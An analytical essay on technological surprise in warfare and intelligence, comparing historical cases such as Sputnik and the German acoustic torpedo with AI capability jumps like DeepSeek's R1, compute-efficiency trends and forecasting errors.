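Langan Riekhof and Lin think that academic papers, patents and international commerce provide ample early warning of new technologies. The hard part is deciding which ones matter. They point out that China's progress towards DeepSeek was visible in public sources and that most AI researchers were not shocked by the result. Policymakers were shocked because they seldom talked to those researchers. Langan Riekhof and Lin therefore recommend continuous monitoring and regular contact with outside experts. This is sensible, but they examined the case afterwards, when they knew which company to look for. They did not test whether someone monitoring thousands of projects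 would have picked out DeepSeek.

The Defense Science Board had already made a similar diagnosis in 2008. In *Report of the Defense Science Board 2008 Summer Study on Capability Surprise*, John and Stein (2010) write that people usually imagine the possible surprises, and that the main problem is failing to decide which ones to act on. They recommend a new office, reporting to the secretary of defense, to assess rivals' emerging capabilities and propose responses. They also recommend a second office to get new equipment to troops quickly, partly because American officials tend to assume that rivals develop weapons as slowly as the Pentagon does.

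The study's technology panel proposed monitoring foreign research in two stages. Software would first search a very wide range of sources for signs of new work (horizon scanning), and analysts would then follow the few projects that seemed most threatening (technology watch). The panel thought automation was essential because journals were publishing over 600,000 scientific articles a year. It suggested following researchers and their collaborations, since projects in every technical field involve people.

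This method works best on groups that publish, but the panel thought surprises were much more likely to come from small groups that hide. It hoped to draw them out with conferences and open competitions, so that staying hidden would mean giving up more. It also wanted to relax rules that discourage American scientists from meeting foreign ones. Such meetings also reveal something about American work, but the panel thought the United States now had more to gain from contact than to lose.

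The panel interviewed companies such as General Electric and Microsoft, as well as American and British government agencies. It reported that the validity of the agencies' forecasts was still uncertain. Its historical cases also suggest that monitoring has limited value, because the panel found that lack of intelligence was not the main cause of surprise over either Sputnik or the Soviet biological weapons programme. After President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, the Americans assumed that the Soviets would see no reason to continue their own programme. The Soviets assumed that the American programme had gone secret, and they expanded theirs. A better search of scientific papers would not have corrected either mistake.

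Purchases can reveal programmes that publish nothing. The Soviet orders for pure calcium did so, but the American analysts trusted their ore figures more.

### Building the rival's weapon and the answer to it

Engineers can find out whether a weapon is feasible by trying to build it. The 2008 technology panel recommended that a "red team" design weapons that an adversary might use against American forces, then build and test prototypes. A "blue team" would develop countermeasures, and the two would compete in unscripted war games. Both teams would include officers and specialists in the other side's culture as well as engineers. The panel wanted small teams, each working on one threatening technology.

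The panel based this advice on organisations with good records, including existing military red teams and Lockheed's Skunk Works, which built the first operational stealth aircraft. Of the government efforts it reviewed, the panel found that only DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for risky research, used experiments to check its predictions. These examples don't show how many unsuccessful organisations used the same methods.

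The idea has some historical support. In early 1941, an American team ordered to make an aerial torpedo work in 45 feet of water might have found the problem difficult but solvable. A failed prototype proves less. If British engineers had tried and failed to build a cordite rocket that could reach London from France, they would have learned nothing about the liquid-fuelled V-2. Langan Riekhof and Lin add that red teams fail when their members don't know how the rival thinks and so act as they themselves would. They want scientists to work within the limits the rival faces, such as a shortage of advanced computer chips.

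The blue team's work can be valuable even if the rival never builds that particular weapon, because the team will know the relevant science when something similar appears. A country can't acquire this knowledge quickly. According to the National Academies committee, infrared sensors became practical for imaging only after decades of work by scientists and engineers. The committee also warns the US Army against simply buying commercial technology. In many defence fields the government is the only customer, so companies have little reason to develop something before the government asks for it.

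The committee compared the Army's main research programmes with many imagined future situations and judged the programmes sufficient for the futures the Army expects. It was more worried that the Army's scenario exercises seldom influenced which research the Army funded. In some fields, private investment seemed to be orders of magnitude larger than the Army's, and the committee recommended reviewing, project by project, whether the Army should do early research there or adopt what others had made. It also proposed extra scenarios for less expected futures, though the exercise can still test the programmes only against dangers somebody has thought of.

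Its evidence on hiring is weaker. The committee believes that scientists who collaborate across organisations are essential to preventing surprise. It looked at more than 30 government job advertisements, mostly for one Army command, and found that fewer than 10% listed collaboration as a desired skill. This shows that the Army rarely asks for the skill, but not that recruiting for it would prevent surprises.

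### Recovery after a technological surprise

Kott thinks it is probably cheaper to become good at recovering from surprise than to study every weapon a rival might build. He gives no figures for either cost. He describes recovery as a series of steps that often overlap:

1. The force recognises that a new weapon is the cause of its losses.
2. It limits the damage, often by retreating or keeping its distance, even though this makes it less effective for a while.
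3. It examines past engagements and runs experiments to find the weapon's weaknesses.
4. It settles on a few tactics or devices that work, then distributes them and trains people to use them.
5. It uses them decisively against the enemy.

The German acoustic torpedo shows how fast this can happen. Submarines first used it in strength in September 1943, against two convoys in the North Atlantic, and sank three escort ships. Within weeks, British escorts were towing an improved version of their existing decoy. The decoy worked, although it interfered with the ship's own sonar.

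Soviet forces in Afghanistan took much longer to adapt to the Stinger, a heat-seeking missile fired from the shoulder. Guerrillas shot down three helicopters with their first Stingers near Jalalabad in September 1986. Pilots could drop flares or fly above the missile's reach, but a helicopter several thousand metres up can do little for soldiers on the ground. Kott says the Soviets took about 18 months to adapt, but this figure comes from Miller's 2014 study in an undergraduate research journal and is best treated as approximate.

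A delay this long would be disastrous in some wars. If a force lost a tenth of its remaining aircraft each month to a new weapon and couldn't replace them, it would have 90% of its original fleet after one month but only 15% after 18. The Soviet Union could withstand the delay because only a small part of its forces was in Afghanistan.

Finkel's *On Flexibility* grades recovery by its result. The best result is complete recovery, with a response that challenges the enemy in turn. The next is neutralising the damage, followed by only reducing it. A force that can't reduce the damage has failed. On this scale, the British probably neutralised most of the damage from the acoustic torpedo.

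Finkel studied seven cases of surprise. The victims recovered in four of them, and he concluded that these victims were more flexible. He means that they had a doctrine that allowed for several ways of fighting, varied units and equipment, commanders who could decide for themselves, and quick ways of spreading lessons. He counts the Soviets in Afghanistan among the failures and blames their rigid doctrine and strict hierarchy.

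This is plausible, but it is easier to call an army flexible after learning that it recovered. Kott and Finkel also disagree about Israel's response to the Sagger missile in 1973. Kott, following Miller, writes that the Israeli tank units couldn't adapt until infantry and artillery joined them. Finkel thinks their commanders adapted fairly quickly without that mix of forces because they were used to improvising. National culture can't be the whole explanation either, because the British dealt with the torpedo in weeks but took months even to notice the German 88 mm gun in North Africa. They responded faster to the torpedo because the navy had a device ready and knew what was sinking its ships.

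Kott himself sees a danger in relying on recovery. Officials with tight budgets may argue that they don't need to buy new weapons now, because surprise will come anyway and they can improvise when it does. The National Academies committee is comforted that, in its view, preventing surprise and reducing its effects require exactly the same approach. Some measures, such as employing good scientists, do serve both purposes. But spare tanks and field exercises help an army recover without helping it learn what a rival's laboratories are developing. The case of the acoustic torpedo supports Kott's objection, since the fast recovery depended on research done before the attack.

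Recovery also requires the victim to survive the first attack. The French in 1940 had about six weeks, too little time to learn a new way of fighting. War on the Rocks treats nuclear weapons as the one exception to the rule that technological surprise is not decisive. If that is right, most new weapons leave time to recover, but a government would be foolish to count on having that time against weapons that could destroy a country in a day.

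### Which remedies help with both problems

Forces that can survive an attack offer some protection against both kinds of surprise. Aircraft spread over twenty bases are harder to destroy completely, whether the enemy attacks at an unexpected time or with an unexpected missile. John and Stein call American nuclear deterrence in the Cold War perhaps the most compelling example of a successful policy against capability surprise, and the same forces also deterred a surprise attack. But this protection still depends on estimating what the enemy's weapons can do, since a concrete shelter is useless against a bomb that can penetrate it.

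Rehearsals can also help against both kinds of surprise. The National Academies committee recommends that the Army practise its response to a technological surprise so that leaders and scientists will lose less time to shock. An exercise in which the enemy attacks earlier than expected with an unfamiliar weapon would test the alert system and the engineers together. Red teams can also expose mirror-imaging about both a rival's plans and his weapons if their members know enough about him.

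Other remedies compete with each other. Money spent on keeping troops ready this year cannot fund research that may matter in ten years. Mobilisation can also take engineers out of their laboratories, especially in a country that depends on reservists. A government that fears an attack next month will reasonably put readiness first, but if that fear persists, it may neglect research for decades.

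Fixed plans help an army respond quickly to the attack it expects, but they can also make it less flexible. Officers who have practised one response many times may be slow to abandon it when a new weapon makes it dangerous. In October 1973, Israeli tank crews reached the canal quickly and then attacked in the way that had worked in 1967. An army can reduce this problem by fixing in advance who must move and when, while leaving commanders free to decide how to fight.

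Attempts to prevent technological surprise can also make a rival more afraid of attack. A red team that builds a prototype missile to test its own country's defences also shows how to build the missile. If a rival learns of the work, it may reasonably suspect a weapons programme and speed up its own. Secrecy may not reassure the rival, since the Soviets expanded their biological weapons programme when they could no longer see an American one. Inspections might reassure it, but would also reveal the defender's countermeasures.

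## Which kind of surprise AI capability jumps resemble

A capability jump is a gain in what AI systems can do that is larger or earlier than informed observers expected. If such jumps resemble misjudging a rival's weapons development, governments should watch rivals' chips, power supplies and spending, much as the Americans watched Soviet uranium. If they are more like a surprise attack, the date is the hardest thing to predict, because a developer can finish a model in private and choose when to reveal it. They may also differ from both, since a model's abilities can surprise the company that built it.

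Langan Riekhof and Lin apply the theory of surprise directly to AI progress. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, an article in the journal International Security, instead examines whether AI can help governments prevent surprise, and lists obstacles such as corrupted data and deception by an enemy's AI.

### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023 and owned by a hedge fund, builds large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to write text. In January 2025 it released R1, which Carnegie Endowment's *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money* (2025) describes as a "reasoning model", one that works through a long chain of steps before it answers. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had pioneered such models in 2024.

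Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* reports that DeepSeek's R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 at a small fraction of the price. On 27 January, Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train advanced AI, lost $589 billion in market value.

The public record supports Langan Riekhof and Lin's view that R1 shocked policymakers but not most AI researchers. DeepSeek had released a preview of R1 in November 2024. In December it released V3, the model it used to build R1, and published V3's training cost. Christopher Manning, a computer scientist quoted in Stanford HAI's *How Disruptive Is DeepSeek?* (2025), says R1 was no surprise to anyone who actively followed open-source AI.

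Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, said in a Hoover Institution (2025) podcast that R1 surprised investors and the CIA but none of Stanford's AI faculty. She learned this at a meeting a couple of weeks after the release, and people often remember being less surprised than they were. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* says that many leading American AI developers were surprised too. Both accounts could be true, because someone who had read the V3 paper might have expected R1 and still been astonished by the stock market's reaction.

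OpenAI had given officials a fairly good estimate of its lead. According to the Washington Times (2025), the company told members of the National Security Council it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024, so an official who took the estimate literally should have expected a rival reasoning model between January and March 2025, and R1 arrived in January.

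So the surprise over R1 was partly the kind of failure Betts found in surprise attacks, where the information exists but leaders don't act on it. Officials may also have had trouble judging what they heard. Condoleezza Rice and Zegart, writing for Fox News, point out that American spy agencies look abroad and have never developed a strong ability to compare American technology with other countries'. An analyst can't say how far behind China is without knowing how advanced American technology is.

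### Missed chips or a missed method

Since 2022 the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and many Americans thought this would hold Chinese AI back. Langan Riekhof and Lin attribute the American surprise at DeepSeek to a failure of imagination. DeepSeek's engineers tailored their software to the chips they had. Programmers had known this technique for decades but largely neglected it while computing power kept getting cheaper. On this account, American observers made the same mistake as the British experts who assumed the V-2 burned cordite.

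Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, thinks DeepSeek was not very short of chips. His *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* cites reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. It could still buy some of these legally, had probably bought others before the United States banned their export in October 2023, and may have smuggled in the rest. If so, observers overlooked a stockpile, as the analysts did in the invented ore calculation. But Amodei competes with DeepSeek and favours tighter export controls, so he has an interest in denying that it had found a way round them. He also admits nobody outside DeepSeek can be certain of the number.

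DeepSeek's own figures suggest that the size of its chip stock mattered less than either account implies. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, 512 chips ran for about 198 hours to train an experimental version and for another 80 hours to train R1 itself. Preparing data took 5,000 more chip-hours. The total was about 147,000 chip-hours, which 50,000 chips could supply in three hours if engineers could divide the work perfectly. Training V3 took roughly three million chip-hours, which cost about $6 million at two dollars each and would occupy the same 50,000 chips for two and a half days.

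These figures leave out research and failed attempts, which may have used far more. Still, an American spy could have counted every chip DeepSeek owned without learning that it was about to produce R1.

DeepSeek's researchers would have been easier to study than its chips. Zegart and a colleague looked up the 223 people credited on the company's five papers and found good information on 201. More than half had never trained outside China. The RAND researchers had studied Soviet physics papers in a similar way, but Soviet physicists then stopped publishing, while DeepSeek was still publishing. Analysts could have made much the same count before January 2025 if they had known that DeepSeek was worth the effort.

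### Why chips are a weaker guide than uranium

Amodei thinks a company can hide $1 billion of spending on chips but would struggle to hide $10 billion. He also thinks a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle. Large data centres also need a lot of electricity, so governments can work out roughly who can train the largest models.

Analysts have much more trouble working out what a smaller stock of chips can do. An analyst in 1949 could assume that a plutonium bomb needed several kilograms of plutonium, and that amount shrank little from year to year. But the computing needed to reach a given level of AI performance falls every year as researchers find better methods. Amodei's team estimated in 2020 that it fell by a factor of about 1.68 a year, and by early 2025 he guessed about four. Published estimates range from about threefold to sixtyfold, partly because researchers define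 the gain differently.

Suppose a dangerous model takes an amount of computing N to train today, and a rival has a smaller amount C. If the requirement falls by a factor g each year, the rival can train an equally good model after

T = ln(N/C) / ln(g)

years. For a rival with a tenth of the computing it would need today, the answer depends almost entirely on g.

| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Requirement after one year | Time until a tenth is enough |
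|---|---|---|
| 1.68-fold | 60% | 4 years 5 months |
| 3-fold | 33% | 2 years 1 month |
| 4-fold | 25% | 1 year 8 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7% | 7 months |

An analyst who knows N and C exactly could still be wrong about the date by a year and a half if she is unsure whether g is 3 or 60. Missing a tenth of the rival's chips would change the date by only about five weeks if g is 3.

Because of the same uncertainty, observers could agree on every fact about DeepSeek and still disagree about whether R1 was a jump that should have surprised them. Amodei argues that V3 was on trend. With a fourfold yearly gain, a model as good as the American ones of a year earlier should have cost about a quarter as much. V3 was somewhat worse than those models, which he generously counts as another factor of two, so it could have cost an eighth as much without breaking the trend. But with the 2020 figure of 1.68,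 the expected saving is only about 3.4-fold, and an eighth of the cost would look like a jump.

Chip counts are still useful evidence of who will stay in front. As Amodei points out, companies use what they save to train even better models, so the developer with the most computing power can keep moving ahead. But a government worried about a particular danger, such as a model that can break into a power grid, needs to know when the second or fifth developer will build one, and chip counts are poor evidence of that.

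### The date of a release

In some ways a developer's choice of when to release a model resembles an attacker's choice of when to strike. The release depends on one decision, and the company can postpone it at the last minute. If an analyst correctly judges that a company plans to release a model in May, and the company then delays until August, she will seem to have raised a false alarm.

Developers can also have better models than the public knows about. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that the Trump administration was still debating how best to release Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two Anthropic models that already existed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a more extreme possibility. If AI systems take over much of AI research, years of progress could happen within months inside a laboratory,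 before outsiders see any of it.

Governments would have strong reasons to keep such progress secret. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) expects other countries to hide any breakthrough that gives them a strategic advantage. Even in the United States, companies share information with the government voluntarily, and the Center for a New American Security (2025) thinks these arrangements will probably be insufficient as companies come to have more to lose from openness.

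But a postponed release differs from a postponed attack. When Hitler put off his offensive in the West, the French and Dutch were safe for a few more weeks, whereas a developer that puts off a release still has the model and may be able to use it. An analyst therefore has to estimate two dates, when the developer acquires the capability and when everyone else finds out. The first is an ordinary capability estimate, and only the second depends on a decision that somebody can reverse overnight. The Soviet atomic test also had a gap between the two dates, but it lasted only days because the explosion scattered debris that American aircraft could collect.

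The faster AI improves, the more outsiders underestimate a company's best model when its release is delayed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures progress in hacking by how long the tasks a model can complete would take a human expert. It first estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, then shortened the figure to 4.7 months. At the slower rate, if a company holds back its best model for six months, the model can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as outsiders think. At the faster rate, it can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long.

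Two newer models then did better than either trend predicted. Progress may have sped up again, or these models may have been unusually good; two results are too few to tell. But an analyst who relied on the first trend would have underestimated progress both times.

Unlike an army with a secret weapon, a commercial developer usually has good reasons to release early, since it wants customers and fears that a rival will release first. DeepSeek published R1's methods and its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone could run or modify it.

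Zegart raises a possibility much closer to surprise attack. A hostile government could deliberately announce a real or invented advance to hurt a foreign company or shake another country's markets, whereas R1's effect on the stock market seems to have been unintended. She notes that such an announcement would work best without warning. It would also be a new way of feigning strength. The harm might not last, though, and investors would be harder to fool a second time.

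In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a rare joint warning about AI. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* reports that the alliance expected hacking abilities like those of the most advanced models to become broadly available within months. This was strategic warning that a capability would spread at an uncertain date, and it named no attacker or target.

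Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports officials as saying that Chinese and Japanese developers were catching up with the leading American models faster than intelligence agencies had expected. That same week, people in Silicon Valley were praising GLM-5.2, a new Chinese model that seemed to match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at long autonomous tasks. First impressions of a new model are often too generous. Even so, it is striking that agencies were apparently still underestimating China's pace 17 months after R1, when they had good reason to watch for it.

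### When the developer doesn't know

Igor Kurchatov would have had a good idea of when the Soviet bomb would be ready, and a well-placed spy in Moscow could have asked him. But an AI developer often doesn't know what its own model can do until somebody tests it, and the testers may not think of the right test.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a simple example. AI models were poor at adding large numbers, and making the models bigger did not steadily improve their scores. Their scores rose sharply when people prompted them to work step by step, which required no new chips or training. An intelligence service with complete access to the developer's offices would have found no sign of the improvement beforehand, because the developer didn't know about it either.

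Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) offers some reassurance that users are likely to discover capabilities a company has missed. It is reasonable to expect that if the company releases its models in small steps, each discovery should come while the stakes are still low. But the first user to discover a capability could be a foreign hacker, months after the model became public.

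Weapons designers also learn by testing. Japanese engineers dropped many torpedoes before one ran properly in shallow water. But they knew what they were trying to achieve, and an American who learned of their aim would have known what to fear. An AI company that trains a model to write software may find that the model has also become good at breaking into software, though no one set that as a goal. In that case, analysts have no adversary's intentions to study. An American company could surprise its own government, which Langan Riekhof and Lin's definition allows for.

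A former intelligence officer writes in The Cipher Brief that AI feels more like something people are discovering than something they are inventing. He also finds warning easier than forecasting, because warnings usually concern vulnerabilities and possibilities, while forecasts have to estimate likelihoods. This suggests that governments could usefully find out now how easily someone could disable a hospital's computers, even though they may be unable to predict which AI model will first be able to do it.

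### Steady trends and sudden scores

The pace of AI progress looks very different depending on the measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into one index. The best model's score on it has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year, and someone who extended that trend would have had few surprises.

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives the opposite impression. It gives a model unfamiliar, game-like puzzles without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The best AI score was 0.50% in March 2026. By September it was 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, the software through which a model receives the puzzles and makes its moves.

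Both results could come from the same gradual improvement. Suppose a task has 50 steps, a model must get every one right, and its chance of success is the same at each step, p. The model then completes the task with probability p⁵⁰.

| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 93% | 2.7% |
| 96% | 13% |
| 99% | 61% |

The left-hand column rises by three points each time. The right-hand column barely changes at first, then jumps by nearly fifty points. The foundation doesn't score its test this way, and the resemblance to its actual figures is a coincidence. But many practical tasks, including most serious attacks on computer networks, require a long series of correct steps. An index made of many tests hides such jumps because they happen at different times and partly average out.

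DeepMind's researchers argue that general capability will improve fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research. They accept that performance on narrow tasks sometimes leaps, but say it almost never goes from chance to above 90% in one step. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 took six months to reach 62.7%, which fits that claim. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are.

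A government could accept everything DeepMind says about general capability and still be surprised by a model's performance on one particular task, because a forecast of the general index is little help in predicting that task. Analysts could get earlier warning by measuring the task's separate steps, where progress shows up before a model can complete the whole task. They would have to know the steps in advance, which is easier for a network intrusion than for an unfamiliar game.

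### What forecasters missed

Forecasters have usually underestimated how quickly AI would improve. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran in 2021, in which professional forecasters predicted AI models' scores on two tests. They expected the best model to solve about 13% of a set of competition mathematics problems by mid-2022, and it solved about 50%. They also underestimated progress on a general knowledge exam, though by much less. AI experts' predictions were less accurate than the forecasters'.

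In a 2022 tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute later assessed, the median AI expert expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030. The median superforecaster, chosen for an excellent record on other subjects, expected it in 2035. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. The experts were closer, but both groups of forecasters had foreseen the achievement and expected it too late, much as the CIA had with the Soviet bomb. In 2026 the institute reported that the median expert still seemed to be substantially underestimating progress.

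The designers of the strategy game Intelligence Rising had a similar experience. They deliberately made AI advance faster in the game than they expected, so that players would take the possibility seriously. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), they admit that this exaggerated pace turned out to be more accurate than their own median estimates. This is one team's judgement of its own game, but it is more credible because the team is admitting an error in its own forecasts.

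If the errors nearly always run in the same direction, forecasters can correct for them by choosing earlier dates. With the Russian weapons that Tracy studied, by contrast, observers overestimated some and underestimated others. But always choosing earlier dates is risky, because progress could slow down, for instance if companies ran short of money or electricity, and forecasters would then raise one false alarm after another. As with weapons, the famous misses may also be a biased sample.

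Checking a forecast, however good, requires a reliable measurement. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it published three figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and said they were not robust. A month earlier, it had warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

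Long tasks are expensive to write and to test on people, so test sets contain few of them. Suppose a set has only eight tasks of more than 16 hours and a model completes four. One more success would raise its rate from 50% to 63%, and one fewer would lower it to 38%, which could change the estimated horizon a lot. These evaluators can test the model directly, and nobody is deceiving them. An intelligence service judging a foreign model it has never used would presumably do worse.

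### AI and the Defense Intelligence Agency's four types

Each of the agency's four types of technological surprise has at least one reasonable counterpart in AI.

| AI development | Closest type |
|---|---|
| Training models to reason before they answer, 2024 | Major breakthrough |
| A model that its developer has not disclosed | Secret progress |
| R1's performance, and the scores on ARC-AGI-3 | Faster progress than expected |
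| DeepSeek's tailoring of software to older chips | New application |
| Better addition from step-by-step prompts | New application, but it surprised the developers too |

Most of the AI capability jumps here are cases of faster progress than expected. Observers knew that the capability was possible, and often who was working on it, but thought it would take longer. The most doubtful classification is that of the new reasoning methods as a breakthrough, a type of surprise that the National Academies describe as rare and usually a discovery that nobody anticipated. Amodei calls these methods a change of paradigm, but they built on techniques that researchers had used for years.

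R1 appears twice because people were surprised both by how good it was and by how its makers had achieved this. Langan Riekhof and Lin instead list it beside Sputnik among unexpected behaviours, since Americans already knew that reasoning models were possible and were surprised that a Chinese company had caught up so soon. This describes the reaction in Washington very well, but it is less useful to an analyst, who would have needed to correct a specific estimate of when a Chinese laboratory could catch up.

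The agency's scheme fits the last row worst. In all four of its types, someone else has the capability first and the victim finds out later. But when people discovered that models could add better if they worked step by step, everyone with access to a model gained the capability at about the same time.

### The case that the jumps are overstated

Sceptics can reasonably say that much of the shock over R1 came from ignorance. Manning saw "nothing totally next generation" in it and called it an impressive job of catching up. Yejin Choi, another Stanford computer scientist, argues that once OpenAI had shown that such a model was possible, others were bound to build one eventually. After Hiroshima, the Soviets likewise knew that an atomic bomb could be built. If a jump means something that informed people did not expect, R1 may not have been one.

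ARC-AGI-3 also exaggerates the change. Its designers look for puzzles that are easy for people and very hard for current AI, so scores have to start near zero and any real progress looks dramatic. A high test score also doesn't show that a model is useful or dangerous. Choi notes that success at mathematics benchmarks doesn't immediately translate into solutions to hard real-world problems.

Tracy gives a more general reason for doubt. People tend to forecast by recalling the most extreme examples they know, so they expect revolutions more often than revolutions happen. He writes that AI is perhaps the most common subject of such predictions today, and he lists a revolution in cyber warfare among the earlier predictions that failed. The Five Eyes' warning of June 2026 is a similar prediction and could fail in the same way.

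These arguments work best against a single episode. They do less to explain why forecasters kept erring in the same direction, or why the UK institute had to shorten its estimate and two models then beat the new one. Tracy's evidence also comes from missiles and bombs, which change slowly once an army has them. If a government waited to see whether AI lived up to its reputation, the system it judged one year might be much weaker than the one it faced the next.

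Overestimating a rival's AI could be dangerous too. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that leaders who fear a rival will gain a monopoly on power through AI may attack that rival first. It notes that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, once proposed a preventive nuclear strike on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In both cases the feared weapon was real or nearly so. A government might act on the same fear about an AI system it had never tested, based on the rival's announcement and chip count.
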